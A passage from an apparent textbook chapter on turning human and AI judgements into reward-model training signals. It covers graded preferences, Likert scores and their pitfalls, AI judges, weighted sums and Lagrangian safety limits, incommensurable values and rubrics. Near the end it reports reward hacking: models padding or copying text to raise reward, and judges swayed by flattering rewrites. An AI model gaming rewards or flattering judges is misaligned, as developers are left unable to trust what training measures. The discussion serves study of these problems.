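with $\zeta_4 = \infty$ and $\zeta_{-4} = -\infty$. Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the negative ones mirror them, and the first response is ahead by 1. The rater then answers "slightly better" with a probability of 24%, "better" with 26%, "significantly better" with 12% and "about equal" with 20%. The remaining 18% is the chance that the rater prefers the other response. Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together to make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible.

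This method also has a problem of scale. If the reward model already places every training example in the right range, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by 2 lowers the loss further, and so does every later doubling. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution exists in that case, and in their experiments the thresholds kept growing. They therefore add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. This keeps the numbers finite, but the developer must also choose the penalty's weight, which influences how large the rewards become.

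They trained reward models from three language models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, which gives 12 combinations. The version with mirrored thresholds had the best average in 7 of them, beating the best fixed-number method by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. A fixed-number method did best in 4 of the other 5. The advantage is modest and less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The stronger argument for learned thresholds is that a developer could not have known in advance which of the three older methods to choose, since each did best at least once.

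Learned thresholds were better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 new comparisons, the method predicted the exact answer 30% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Adding thresholds to the older reward models after training gave 16% and 49% at best. The method also tolerated raters who were consistently off by one step, because the thresholds moved to compensate.

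The paper reports a further gain over the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Ranking errors on one benchmark fell from 433 to 282, and their average size, measured as the reward difference in the wrong direction, fell by 87%. The drop in number is solid evidence, but the drop in size is harder to interpret because the two reward models have different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps one model's rewards small, so some of its errors may look smaller only for that reason.

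Asking raters how much better a response is can separate the spelling error from the medical danger, provided that they call fixing the first "slightly better" and fixing the second "significantly better". The same thresholds apply to every prompt, so raters must mean the same thing by these words for a letter as for a medical answer. The top rating also has no upper limit, so raters may choose "significantly better" both when the worse response recommends a dangerous dose and when it is an unreadable letter.

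The proof about Ana and Ben still works with graded answers. Suppose one model gives a significantly better medical answer, another writes two slightly better letters, and Ana and Ben both grade the three improvements this way. If Ana values a significant improvement as much as three slight ones, but Ben values it only as much as one and a half, Ana prefers the first model and Ben prefers the second, even though their answers are again identical.

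## Scoring a response on a graded scale

Comparisons do not show whether the better of two letters is good enough to send. To find out, a developer can ask raters to score each letter by itself, usually from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Researchers call this a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert.

Scores also let a developer see that a model writes better letters than recipes. Scoring takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair of responses. Eight responses to one prompt need eight scores, or 28 pairwise comparisons.

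Averaging scores requires three assumptions. The steps on the scale must be equal, so that going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5. Each rater must apply the same standard from the first response to the last. Different raters must also share a standard, so that a 4 means the same from all of them. A single comparison between two responses requires none of these assumptions, but turning many comparisons into rewards requires those of the Bradley–Terry model.

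### Uneven steps and rounding

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue systematically against average scores. They discuss tests that rank language models by the average score of their texts, but training on scores maximises the same average.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky first object that nobody can verify that the steps between scores are equal. Uneven steps can reverse the order of two averages, as in the earlier example of models P and Q. In an earlier survey that they cite, 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason. Many researchers *standardise* scores by subtracting a rater's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rater's scores vary. This does not correct uneven steps, because it shifts and rescales all of a rater's scores in the same way. If a rater sees the step from 1 to 2 as twice as large as the step from 2 to 3, the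 numerical gaps are still equal both before and after standardising.

Averages can mislead even when the steps are equal, because raters have to round their opinions to whole numbers. For example, a rater whose utilities run from 0 to 5 might always round up.

| | True worth of two texts | True average | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 and 2 | 2.0 |
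| Model Y | 1.1 and 2.1 | 1.6 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 |

The worse pair gets the higher average. In general, let $u$ be the true worth of a text, $\lceil u \rceil$ the score after rounding up, and $r = \lceil u \rceil - u$ the amount that rounding adds. If X is truly better, the scores reverse the order whenever

$$\mathbb{E}_Y[r] - \mathbb{E}_X[r] > \mathbb{E}_X[u] - \mathbb{E}_Y[u]$$

In the example, rounding up adds 0.9 to Y's average and nothing to X's, so Y scores higher even though X's true average is 0.4 higher. Rounding up always adds less than 1, so a reversal can only happen if the true averages are less than one point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that such small gaps are common, since most new systems improve only slightly on older ones. Rounding to the nearest whole number can also reverse the ranking. Texts worth 2.4 and 2.4 score 2 and 2, while texts worth 1.6 and 2.6, which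 have a lower true average, score 2 and 3.

The proof does not show how often this happens. If the quality of each model's texts varies widely, rounding up adds about half a point to both averages, so the effect mostly cancels. The risk is greater when one model's texts cluster just above a step. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, which removes the rounding, though the steps may still not be equal.

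### Why raters need a shared best and worst text

A finer scale also doesn't ensure that raters use it in the same way. Suppose one rater gives Letter 1 a score of 90 and Letter 2 a score of 10, while three others give them 45 and 55. Letter 1 has the higher average, 56.25 to 43.75, although three of the four raters prefer Letter 2. This may be fair if the first rater feels much more strongly than the others, but not if that rater simply likes extreme numbers, and we can't tell from the scores which is true.

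The problem arises because the zero and the unit of a person's utility are arbitrary. Two fixed points settle both, just as the freezing and boiling points of water define the Celsius scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a proof from 2003 by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. It shows that averaging across raters is justified if they all agree on the best and the worst possible text and give each of these the same number. (Even this treats the distance from worst to best as equally important to everybody.)

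In translation, a developer can roughly fix the ends of the scale by showing raters one correct translation and one wrong one. Open-ended writing has no such fixed points. The best letter from a tenant to a landlord might be a short reminder, a formal legal notice or a friendly appeal, and raters would disagree about which. They would also disagree about the worst, which could be a threat of violence or a letter in which the tenant admits to wrecking the flat.

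Better scales do not resolve their earlier objection that one offensive text can make a whole system unusable, because the objection applies to any average.

### Averages and whole-system judgements of GPT-3

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters to compare whole models instead. Each rater reads several texts from two models and estimates the percentage chance that the first is the better writer, and the researchers average these estimates. Raters don't need to agree on what the best and worst texts would be, because 50% means "no preference" to anyone who understands probability.

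Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this on stories by people and by four versions of GPT-3 (from smallest to largest, ada, babbage, curie and davinci). Ninety crowdworkers read stories for five prompts without knowing which ones people had written. They scored the stories from 1 to 5 and also gave percentages. Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected raters to prefer each version to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to ada's, and to have no preference between human stories and davinci's.

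| Expected result | Average estimated chance | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| babbage better than ada | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| curie better than babbage | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci better than curie | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| people better than ada | 58.0% | +0.82 |
| people equal to davinci | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The percentages gave all five expected results, while the average scores gave only two. But the averages ranked the four versions of GPT-3 as expected, and two of the differences were just too small to be statistically significant. The count also depends on a lenient significance level of 10%. At the more usual 5%, the percentages no longer establish that people beat ada and the scores no longer separate people from davinci, so the count becomes 4 to 3. This makes the study weaker evidence against scores than "5 to 2" suggests.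 The new method gives no number for a single story, so developers can use it to test a finished model but not to reward one during training.

### Scores and comparisons of the same texts

Comparing two things directly can be more accurate than scoring each and checking which score is higher. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 people each, randomly asking each person either for numbers or for choices between pairs. They then converted the numbers into choices. The direct choices had fewer errors in all seven experiments, for example 17% instead of 46% for distances between cities, and took less time. This suggests that people do not compare two things by first putting a number on each.

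The advantage of direct choices was smallest for rating advertising taglines, the task closest to judging writing. Direct choices conflicted with each other 29% of the time, and scores converted into choices did so 31% of the time. A comparison also contains less information than a score, so Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better only if their error rate is low enough. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers, which is difficult for letters because they rarely have a known answer.

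In an early attempt to train on scores, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and colleagues tried to improve a translation system with 148,000 star ratings that users of an e-commerce site had given to about 70,000 translated product titles. The system failed to learn from them. The same methods worked when a computer simulated the feedback, so the researchers blamed unreliable ratings.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) then collected judgements more carefully, using 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from a collection of translated TED talks. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the two translations in each pair. Some items appeared twice, to check whether raters agreed with themselves. The table gives Krippendorff's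 alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Only the less disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Same rater, second time | 0.40 | 0.51 |

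Raters agreed about equally in both tasks before the scores were standardised. Standardising raised agreement on the scores because it corrected for some raters being consistently stricter than others, a problem that comparisons don't have. (The two filtered figures for scores also include standardising.) Raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few raters.

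The reward model trained on scores was also better than the one trained on comparisons. On new translations, its rewards had a correlation of 0.22 with closeness to a human translation, compared with 0.13 for the other model. Reinforcement learning then raised the translation system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on scores and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. These are small effects from a small dataset, and the researchers measured success by similarity to existing translations rather than by asking people. The gap in correlation was at least as large when both reward models learned from simulated judgements without human error (0.26 and 0.13). The scores therefore probably produced a better reward model because each one carried more information, not because people gave them more reliably.

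### When a score and a choice disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for the same chatbot responses. They converted the scores into choices and found that these differed from the direct comparisons in about 59% of 500 human cases and 58% of 42,000 cases judged by GPT-3.5. (Their text swaps the two figures, but their tables give them this way round.)

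This sounds as if the two methods contradict each other most of the time, but most of the differences involve ties.

| | Human raters | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one method, preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

A rater can consistently give two responses a 5 and then prefer one of them, because a seven-point scale cannot record a small difference. True reversals are less common, but when scoring and comparison both produced a winner, human raters' winners differed about a third of the time (14.2 out of 41.5). Some of this is ordinary disagreement between raters. Even within the comparison task, a fourth rater agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie.

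The rating method can also change what raters pay attention to. In one example, raters who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Raters who scored the same responses separately marked the dense one down because it did not follow the instructions. Instructions are a natural standard for judging a single response, while seeing two responses together draws attention to their differences.

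Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on GPT-3.5's judgements. For each new prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses, and they kept the one with the highest reward. They measured how often people preferred this response to one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons improved this win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Each reward model outperformed the other in the kind of test that matched its training, so a test that uses only comparisons is likely to favour the model trained on comparisons.

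### A test on matched data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison. Raters at a commercial firm saw a prompt and two responses, scored each response for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said how much better it was. The researchers used this data to train reward models, each starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which the better response should get the higher reward.

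| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with a margin for strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strong preferences weighted more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Training on scores beat training on plain comparisons by 1.5 points on RewardBench, even though the benchmark itself consists of comparisons. Giving strong preferences more weight reduced the gap to 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the judgement matters less than using all the information in it. The results fit that conclusion, although a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

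Combining scores and comparisons worked best because each contained information the other lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Scores made the rewards easier to interpret. The reward model trained on scores normally produces numbers between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can discard every response below 3. The best model trained on comparisons produced rewards from −33.5 to 2.65 on the same benchmark, and that range has no cutoff for a good enough response.

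Raters in this study saw both responses while they scored them, which probably made their scores more consistent than scores for isolated texts. The researchers also dropped 10% of the pairs because raters disagreed too widely and about 22% because raters showed no clear preference. The study is therefore better evidence about careful scores than about star ratings that users click in passing.

### What scores contain besides a ranking

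Researchers often deal with inconsistent raters by keeping only the order of each rater's scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this discards useful information, however distorted the raters' scales are. In their simplest case, two texts are randomly assigned to two raters, one each. Rankings are useless here because each rater scores only one text.

Suppose a lenient rater would give the better text a 5 and the worse one a 4, while a strict rater would give them 2 and 1. If the lenient rater gets the better text, the scores are 5 and 1, and the higher score is right. If the strict rater gets it, the scores are 2 and 4, and the higher score is wrong. Always trusting the higher score therefore succeeds half the time, no better than a coin toss. But the gap is larger when the higher score is right, 4 points instead of 2. Wang and Shah choose the text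 with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(d)}{2}$$

where $d$ is the gap and $w$ is any function that rises with $d$ and stays between 0 and 1. With $w(d) = d/(1+d)$, this rule is right 90% of the time in the first case and about 17% in the second, or 53% on average. The theorem guarantees more than 50% for any two raters, provided that each of them gives the better text a higher score than they would give the worse one.

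The gain is small, and a five-point scale often breaks that condition, because two unequal texts can get the same score. Wang and Shah also warn that crowdworkers who spend little time on each item may give scores that contradict their own rankings. Still, the theorem shows that distorted scores can, in principle, contain more information than a ranking.

### Two texts side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) separates two changes that usually happen together: showing raters a second text and asking them for a choice instead of a grade. Professional translators judged the same translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time and graded the severity of each, did the same with two translations side by side, or chose the better of two translations. The researchers calculated scores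 from the number and severity of the errors.

| Agreement between translators (alpha) | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement was highest when translators saw two translations side by side and graded each one. Asking them only to choose the better one was about a third cheaper but improved agreement very little. Grading side by side was also more consistent. When the same error occurred in both Chinese-to-English translations, translators marked it in both 67.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% when they saw one translation at a time. Grading one at a time, grading side by side and choosing the better translation all ranked the translation systems similarly.

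These results may not fully apply to ratings from 1 to 5, because marking errors is a more structured task. But they suggest that much of the benefit of comparisons comes from seeing two texts at once, so a developer can show raters two texts together and still collect scores.

### Scores from AI judges

Developers now often use language models to rate responses. AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, but they don't necessarily keep a stable standard. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 AI judges score each response ten times. At least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. Good responses typically got more than 8 out of 10 and worse ones only slightly less, which left many ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes cases where an AI judge scores one response lower than another but prefers it when comparing the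 two directly.

Ties matter when scores are used to choose between responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses, once by scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two. The scores tied in 59.8% of pairs and the comparisons in 3.9%. Choosing by score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would make over random ones, and choosing by comparison achieved 61%. In a related test GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers, so a 100-point scale does not guarantee fine distinctions.

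That test also showed that a judge's overall correlation with reference scores, the usual check, can overstate how well it compares responses to the same prompt. Across 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the agreement was about which prompts had better responses overall. That agreement doesn't help in training, because adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. Landesberg did not train a model, but a model trained on such a reward would learn less than the overall correlation suggests.

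These results do not settle the matter in favour of comparisons, because scores did better when Landesberg had judges choose among four responses and accounted for the extra comparisons required. How well scores work also depends heavily on the judge. In a smaller test of five judges, choosing by score achieved 19% of the possible improvement when Llama 3.3 was the judge and 69% when GPT-5.2 was.

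Comparisons can also magnify differences that should not count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the response that an AI judge had liked less so that it sounded more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judge then changed its preference in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the responses separately. In another experiment, both responses followed all the formatting instructions the judges were checking. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

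*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern by asking two small OpenAI models to judge the same pairs of responses 50 times. The average scores of the two responses differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. The judges still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict. The study used only 29 tasks and deliberately paired responses of similar quality, so verdicts would probably be steadier when the differences are obvious.

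Coarse scores hide small differences between responses, whether these are real improvements or just a more confident tone, while direct comparisons reveal them. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer comparisons when they need to separate two good answers, and scores when they fear that a model will learn to flatter the judge.

Reinforcement learning adds a practical reason to give each response its own number. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which is about generating images, notes that comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when a model produces many outputs per prompt. Comparing each output with only a few others takes less, but the output's reward then depends on which others it is compared with. The paper therefore uses comparisons to help train the reward model and single scores to train the image generator. Developers of text models also combine scores and comparisons.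 Lambert describes datasets that pair the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a random lower-scoring one, which turns scores into comparisons. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that these converted comparisons trained weaker reward models than direct comparisons did.

### The averages for the three messages

In the landlord example, the average scores are 4.2 for the firm and polite message (A), 3.0 for the insulting one (B) and 2.2 for the useless one (C). Some of this order holds even if the steps between scores are unequal. Every rater scored A above C, so A stays ahead of C whatever the size of the steps. If the scores from 1 to 4 keep their values, A also stays ahead of B unless a 5 counts as 11 or more.

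Rounding cannot reverse the order of A and B either, because their averages are 1.2 points apart. But B and C are only 0.8 apart. If the raters rounded up, B's true average could be just above 2.0 and C's as high as 2.2, which would put the useless message ahead of the insulting one.

The distances between the responses are less certain than their order. Standardising each rater's scores is a routine correction for strict and lenient raters, but here it changes what the model learns, because the gap between A and B goes from 1.5 times the gap between B and C to about 3 times. Rater 3 used only the scores from 2 to 4, so standardising gives that rater's dislike of B more weight.

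The average of 3.0 for B also does not match any rater's opinion. Two raters gave the message a 5, two gave it a 2 and one gave it a 1. A dull letter that all five raters scored at 3 would get the same reward.

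## Reducing several qualities to one number

Rater 3 scored the insulting message (B) at 2 and the useless one (C) at 3. The 2 may combine strong opinions that B would probably get the deposit back and that no tenant should send it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that people weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity when they choose between responses, while the reward model learns only which response they chose. So even a single rater has to trade some qualities against others, and neither a score nor a choice shows how.

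Suppose a developer instead asks one rater for two scores from 0 to 10. Message A is firm and polite, but the rater finds it slightly sharp because it mentions going to court.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Toxicity | 1 | 6 | 0 |

### Weights, priorities and limits

Developers usually combine such scores with a *weighted sum*. The reward is then usefulness minus $\lambda$ times toxicity, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is how many points of usefulness the developer would give up to avoid one point of toxicity. A *strict priority* instead favors the response with lower toxicity and uses usefulness only to break ties. A *limit* rules out every response above a certain toxicity and picks the most useful of the rest.

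| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 2 | B, A, C |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | 5 | −4 | 2 | A, C, B |
| Weighted sum, λ = 10 | −3 | −52 | 2 | C, A, B |
| Strict priority, least toxic first | – | – | – | C, A, B |
| Limit, toxicity at most 3 | 7 | ruled out | 2 | A, C |

A comes first under moderate penalties and under the limit. The choice between B and C matters when a model has not yet learned to write letters like A. With a penalty of λ, B earns 8 − 6λ and C earns 2, so they tie at λ = 1. A penalty of 0.5 favours B, the insulting letter, and a penalty of 2 favours C, the useless one. The limit of 3 also favours C, but a limit of 7 would favour B. The rater's scores are the same in every case, so whoever sets the penalty or the limit decides between the two letters.

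Strict priority puts C ahead of A because of a single point of toxicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two versions of this idea from the philosopher James Griffin. One value "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. "Discontinuity" is a weaker relation in which this holds only once there is enough of the other value. The weaker version suits the landlord better. A developer could require usefulness of at least 5 and then prefer the least toxic letter, which would select A.

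Vamplew and colleagues objected that a weighted sum always misses some compromises, and a limit can select some of these. Suppose a sarcastic letter (D) scores 4.5 for usefulness and 3 for toxicity. D beats C only if λ is below 0.83 and beats B only if λ is above 1.17, so D does not rank first of the three at any λ. If each letter's toxicity can be at most 3, D is the best of the three. The drawback is that a letter with a toxicity of 3.1 is ruled out while one with a toxicity of 2.9 is not penalised at all.

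### Turning a limit into a penalty

A *Lagrange multiplier* turns a limit into a penalty that rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Let $r$ be the usefulness of a response, $c$ its toxicity and $\tau$ the highest average toxicity the developer will accept. The problem

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau$$

then becomes

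$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau)$$

For any fixed λ, the model trains on the weighted sum $r - \lambda c$. The training program then compares the average toxicity with the limit, changes λ in proportion to the difference, and resumes training.

Suppose the model can write only B and C, the reference model writes them equally often, and β (the weight of the KL penalty) is 0.5. The limit on average toxicity is 1.5. Each change to λ is a tenth of the amount by which the average exceeds the limit, and we assume the model reaches its ideal policy before the next change.

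| λ | Share of letters that are B | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 0.45 | 99.9% | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 77% | 4.6 |
| 1.21 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 1.11 | 22% | 1.3 |
| 1.09 | 26% | 1.6 |

The penalty settles at about 1.09, where the model writes B a quarter of the time. Economists call this value a *shadow price*, the rate at which the objective would improve if the developer relaxed the limit slightly.

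The example also shows that a policy can meet a limit on an average while one letter in four still insults the landlord, because the useless letters offset the insulting ones. Like the weighted sum, this method can also pass over D. With an average limit of 3, writing B and C equally often gives an average usefulness of 5, compared with 4.5 from always writing D.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to language models. Their crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One model learned a helpfulness reward from the rankings. Another learned a cost, $c$, by minimising

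$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_w) - c(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, c(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful response of a pair, $y_l$ the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the cost of harmful responses above 0 and that of harmless ones below 0, which gives the cost a meaningful zero that comparisons alone cannot supply.

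Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a cost of at most 0 for every response. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. Each round after the first added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone.

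They also tested seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. The extreme ones sacrificed one quality for the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable penalty. In theory, a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier's final value has the same ideal policy. The multiplier is therefore useful because it finds this value and corrects the balance as the model changes. Raters also agreed with each other more often when asked about each quality separately, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference.

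Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the penalty without training the language model. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. Raising λ never raises the average cost of the ideal policy, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this value was 0.6. With smaller values the average cost exceeded the limit, and larger values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

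The benefit almost disappeared when GPT-4o-mini judged the results, because its ratings barely changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models in the main test. Chittepu and colleagues infer that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into one. This is plausible, but it means the evidence for the method depends on reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. It also suggests that an AI judge asked for two scores may not make two separate judgements.

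*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses the problem with averages in training. Its constraint compares the new model's whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model. Under a strict version of this constraint, the new model must be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm, so harmless letters cannot compensate for a few vicious ones. The paper reports fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF and competitive helpfulness. Developers still have to choose the reference model and how heavily to weight the worst cases.

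### When neither response is better

All these rules assume that there is a right exchange rate between usefulness and toxicity, or at least a right priority or limit. Philosophers call two things incommensurable if they "lack a common measure" (Chang, 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). The typing-error test for a missing preference is a version of the *small-improvement argument*, the best-known argument that some things cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose the rater has read B and C carefully and finds neither better. Let B+ be a copy of B with one typing error corrected.

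1. B is not better than C.
2. C is not better than B.
3. B+ is better than B.
4. B+ is not better than C.
5. If B and C were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than C.

Neither B nor C is better than the other (premises 1 and 2), and premises 3, 4 and 5 together imply that they are not equally good. This contradicts the completeness axiom, which requires B to be better than C, worse than C or equally good.

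No single number per letter can therefore fit the rater's judgements. Premises 1 and 2 imply that $r(B) = r(C)$, and premise 3 implies that $r(B^{+}) > r(B)$. Together these give $r(B^{+}) > r(C)$, which contradicts premise 4. Two numbers per letter, one for each quality, would fit if a letter counts as better only when it is at least as good on both qualities and better on one. Under this rule, $B^{+}$ is better than $B$, but neither is better than $C$.

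A reward model still has to give each letter a single number. Suppose the rater compares each pair 100 times, picks B+ over B 99 times, and splits the choices evenly for the other two pairs. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives rewards of −0.74 for B, 0 for C and 0.74 for B+. These rewards imply that correcting a typing error in B turns a letter worse than C into one better than C.

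One reply is that one of the letters is better, or they are equally good, but the rater does not know which. A rater can fail to see that B is better even when it is, so premises 1, 2 and 4 lack support. On this view, a correct reward exists, and more information could reveal it. This reply is convincing if the rater is unsure how landlords react to insults, but less so if the rater knows exactly what each letter would achieve and still cannot rank them.

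Another reply is that "better than" is vague, as "tall" is. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Gustafsson (2013) also rejects the argument because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. In the weighted sum, suppose every λ from 0.9 to 1.1 is an acceptable reading of the rater's values, and that correcting the typing error adds 0.1 to usefulness. At λ = 0.9, the rewards for B and B+ are 2.6 and 2.7, both above C's 2. At λ = 1.1, they are 1.4 and 1.5, both below C's. Each value of λ gives a consistent set of rewards and makes one of the premises false, but the rater's judgement doesn't determine which value to use. This reply preserves the claim that suitable numbers exist, but the developer still has to choose among them.

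The tenant still has to send a letter, but somebody could choose it by tossing a coin, which would not make it the better letter. There is good reason to choose consistently, though, because a rater who accepts any swap for something that is not worse could exchange B+ for C, then C for B, and end up with the typing error again. Giving each letter a single number prevents this. That justifies adopting some reward for B and C, but it does not show that the difference between their rewards measures anything.

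### Separate rewards for separate errors

A developer can postpone the choice of weights by collecting judgements of each quality separately. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* did this in 2023 for long answers to factual questions. Workers marked three types of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. A separate reward model learned to detect each type. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, and the factual model did the same for each sentence. The completeness model, trained on comparisons, gave the whole answer one number.

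The researchers combined these rewards back into a single number by adding them up with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. They chose the weights themselves. Marking errors took workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers overall. In a test on 200 questions, the resulting model's answers were more complete than those of a model trained on overall comparisons in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They also contained fewer factual errors. Raters preferred them overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, but that difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be chance.

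The researchers also changed the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed. The percentages are the share of the text that the reward models marked as free of each error.

| Weight for relevance | Relevant | Factual | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 110 |

This pattern arises partly because padding an answer raises the reward. With the standard weights, a true but irrelevant sentence consisting of one part gains 0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant, for a net reward of 0.2. The net reward falls to 0.1 with a relevance weight of 0.4 and rises to 0.3 with a weight of 0.2. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of text from its sources and its answers became nearly twice as long.

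### Rubrics and who sets their weights

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good response, usually with a weight for each. A checklist is a simple rubric in which a response either meets each criterion or does not. Developers now often write rubrics for individual prompts and have an AI judge check responses against them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that models often find shortcuts to a high reward because developers have compressed complex goals into one number. It presents rubrics as a middle ground between rigid automatic checks and a single overall score.

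But training compresses the rubric again. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

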